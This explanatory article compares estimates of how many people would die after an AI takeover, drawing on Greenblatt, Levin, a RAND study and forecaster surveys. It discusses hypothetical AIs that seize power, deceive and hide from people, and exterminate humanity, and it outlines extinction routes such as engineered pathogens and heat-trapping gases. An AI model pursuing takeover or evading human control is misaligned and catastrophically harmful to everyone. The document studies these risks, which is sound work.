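After these steps, he estimates about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He then adds two other causes.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | A further 10% chance that a large share of people die |
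| AIs that actively want to kill or transform people | 4% | A further 4% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people would die on average. That adds another 26 percentage points, so the average share of people who would die across all cases is roughly 50%.

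Writing down the steps lets readers see where they disagree. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 85% chance that the AIs care at least a little. A commenter on the notes accepted the argument's structure but could give no more than 10% to 15% for this, mostly because of possible future dealings with aliens. Since Greenblatt expects everyone to die if the AIs have no such motive, lowering its chance from 85% to 15% raises the chance of extinction to at least 85%. Neither the 85% nor the 15% for the motive comes from data.

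People also revise such estimates easily. One commenter on Soares's essay first gave a 50% chance that an AI would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover. When asked why it was so high, the commenter thought "a bit more" and lowered it to about a third, then later edited the original comment to 20%. Christiano's figure, also around 50%, is for a less severe outcome, a takeover that involves billions of deaths. He thinks an AI is more likely to kill people because of conflict, or because it has a particular preference that conflicts with their survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre, than because it is indifferent and wants their resources.

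Neither Christiano nor Greenblatt thinks the answer should change how seriously people take the risk. Christiano considers the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone?

In a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, the writer John Clark Levin disagrees mainly about the pattern of outcomes. He expects superintelligence to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. He gives a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% of the population and only an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%. He assigns the remaining 29% to extinction or the survival of a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions under an AI's complete control.

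These figures cover every future with superintelligence, including those without a takeover. If there is a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. One can get that result by leaving out the 63% of futures with few deaths and assuming that half of humanity dies on average in the middle range, which gives (29 + 4) / 37, or 89%. This assumes that none of the futures with few deaths involve a takeover. If 10 of the 63 percentage points were instead takeovers in which almost nobody died, the expected share of deaths in a takeover would fall to 70%. Christiano's view that a very powerful AI could disarm humanity very easily suggests that some takeovers might go that way.

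Levin gives several reasons for expecting the extremes. He doubts people would die passively while an AI's factories heated the planet. They would fight, and either they would win or the AI would exterminate them to remove the threat. Societies also tend to hold out until their defences fail and then suffer losses all at once. Hospitals keep deaths in a pandemic down until they are full, and an army may protect civilians from massacre until it loses. He also thinks an AI that could kill half of humanity could probably kill everyone many times over, just as nuclear powers went within a few decades from being unable to destroy one city centre quickly to being able to destroy tens of thousands.

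He compares this to air accidents. Most kill nobody, but roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. Only a narrow range of speeds and angles produces an impact that about half of the passengers survive.

The passengers in the comparison share one cabin and one impact, whereas humanity is spread over every continent, and killing the last few people is much harder than killing most of them. The argument that people would fight back applies better to an AI still struggling for control than to one that has completed a takeover, which already has effectively all the power and need not fear a revolt. The point about defences failing all at once seems stronger because it explains why deaths could jump from low to very high, but it does not explain why they would reach 100%.

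Levin's last argument is harder to answer. He says that when today's AI systems defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a hallucinating, unstable or deliberately malicious persona, and seldom because they have calmly worked out their interests. An AI in such a persona might kill people even if doing so badly damaged its own interests, in which case arithmetic about billionths of the universe would have little to do with what it did. This weakens both Christiano's reassurance and Soares's argument, which assumes an AI that efficiently collects resources for its goals.

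Clustering matters for arguments from conquest because a proportionality premise implies that the death toll rises gradually with the attacker's advantage. Most of the Indigenous population of Mexico died, and an AI would have a larger advantage than the Spaniards had, so on this premise it would kill a somewhat larger share of humanity. If Levin is right, hardly any futures have a death toll in that range. A larger advantage would change the odds between two very different outcomes rather than gradually raise the typical death toll. Averages are also misleading. Levin's figures imply that about a third of humanity would die on average, yet he thinks a toll anywhere near a third is very unlikely. Subjugation with few deaths and extinction could result from different motives in equally powerful AIs, so the first would not be a half-way point to the second.

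The historical record does not cluster like this. The Moriori lost 94% of their population and central Mexico perhaps 80% to 96%, so both fall in the range to which Levin gives 8%. He could reply that no human conqueror had an AI's ability to kill, which may be true, but then his pattern of outcomes has to rest on his view of what superintelligence would be like, with no support from the conquests.

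### Could an AI reach everyone?

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the means of extinction in 2025. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician set out to test the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They left aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

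Nuclear weapons would most likely not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, it could not target everyone directly or cover all farmland with radiation. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

**Disease** is a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of engineered pathogens might kill nearly everyone it infected, and an AI might be able to spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

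Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer's team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual production of plastic, would leave no habitable place on Earth. This route avoids the problem of the last survivors, because nobody can hide from the climate for long without a great deal of technology.

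The researchers concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but possible. An AI would need four things:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

These obstacles are serious for an AI that tries to exterminate humanity while humans are still in charge, but most of them are gone after a takeover. An AI with effectively all the power already controls the chemical plants and has no need to hide. It might still depend on people to run its machines, but only until it had enough robots. It would still need the aim of exterminating humanity, which the study deliberately left aside. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* makes a similar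 objection and adds that an AI that had permanently taken control could take as long as it liked.

The Observatory goes too far when it cites historical genocides as proof that killing a population is easy for whoever controls it. Nearly all of those genocides, including some of the worst, left survivors. They show that control makes mass murder easier, but they are much weaker evidence that it makes total extermination easy. The paper's point about time is better, because an isolated village that can survive a pandemic for three years may not survive a search that lasts for centuries.

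Vermeer also writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, whereas Greenblatt thinks that an accidental by-product of industry is the most likely cause of extinction. The two claims are compatible because they concern different situations. RAND examined nuclear war, disease and climate change with roughly present-day industry, while Greenblatt has in mind an economy so large that its waste heat could boil the oceans. If such an economy is possible, extinction would not require a plan. The RAND study does not settle whether future engineering could produce such an economy, or how soon after a takeover.

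### What forecasters expect

Several groups have asked forecasters for the overall chance of extinction, which takes into account that a takeover may never happen. The most thorough early attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions and tried to persuade one another between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Forecasters with low figures doubted, among other things, that an AI could kill people everywhere, even though the tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

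The same people also estimated the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The medians were about 2% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. Dividing the median extinction estimates by these figures is crude, but it suggests that superforecasters expected a little under a fifth of such catastrophes to end in extinction, and AI experts a quarter. These shares are quite close, so the eightfold difference between the groups' extinction estimates comes mainly from their disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is.

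It is unclear which group deserves more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters' and experts' predictions on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall. In any case, skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to predictions about the end of the century.

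The Forecasting Research Institute followed up in 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 0.1% among the sceptics and at least 20% in the concerned group. Their estimates for very bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years were much closer, at about 30% and 40%. But those outcomes included large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so part of the agreement may come from the broader question.

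Newer figures are just as far apart. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) cites expert estimates of a 0.3% risk that AI causes a catastrophe by 2030, rising to 2% by the middle of the century. That month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally put the chance above 10% within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a number sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She is right, but the low estimates are also judgements without data, because no one has observed an AI takeover.

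| Figure | Who gives it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light | Yudkowsky | Geometry |
| A few hundred million tonnes of certain gases could make the Earth uninhabitable | Vermeer, in Scientific American | Calculation from physical data |
| Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions | Forecasting Research Institute | Recorded predictions and outcomes |
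| Sparing humans would cost an AI a billionth of its resources or less | Christiano and Greenblatt | Judgement, informed by astronomy |
| 25% chance of extinction after a takeover | Greenblatt | Judgement, in explicit steps |
| 89% of people die on average after a takeover | Levin | Judgement |
| 0.38% and 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | Superforecasters and AI experts | Medians of many judgements |

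News reports often blur the difference between takeover and extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. The headline presents this as support for a warning about extinction, but Christiano has long held that people might well survive a loss of control. Forecasters can make the same mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes an estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but in 2025 he gave 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly".

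Even a figure that is clearly about extinction is compatible with very different beliefs about takeover. If a quarter of takeovers lead to extinction, as Greenblatt thinks, a 10% chance of extinction through takeover requires a 40% chance of takeover. Levin's figures imply that about 78% of takeovers end in extinction or something close to it, in which case a 13% chance of takeover would be enough.
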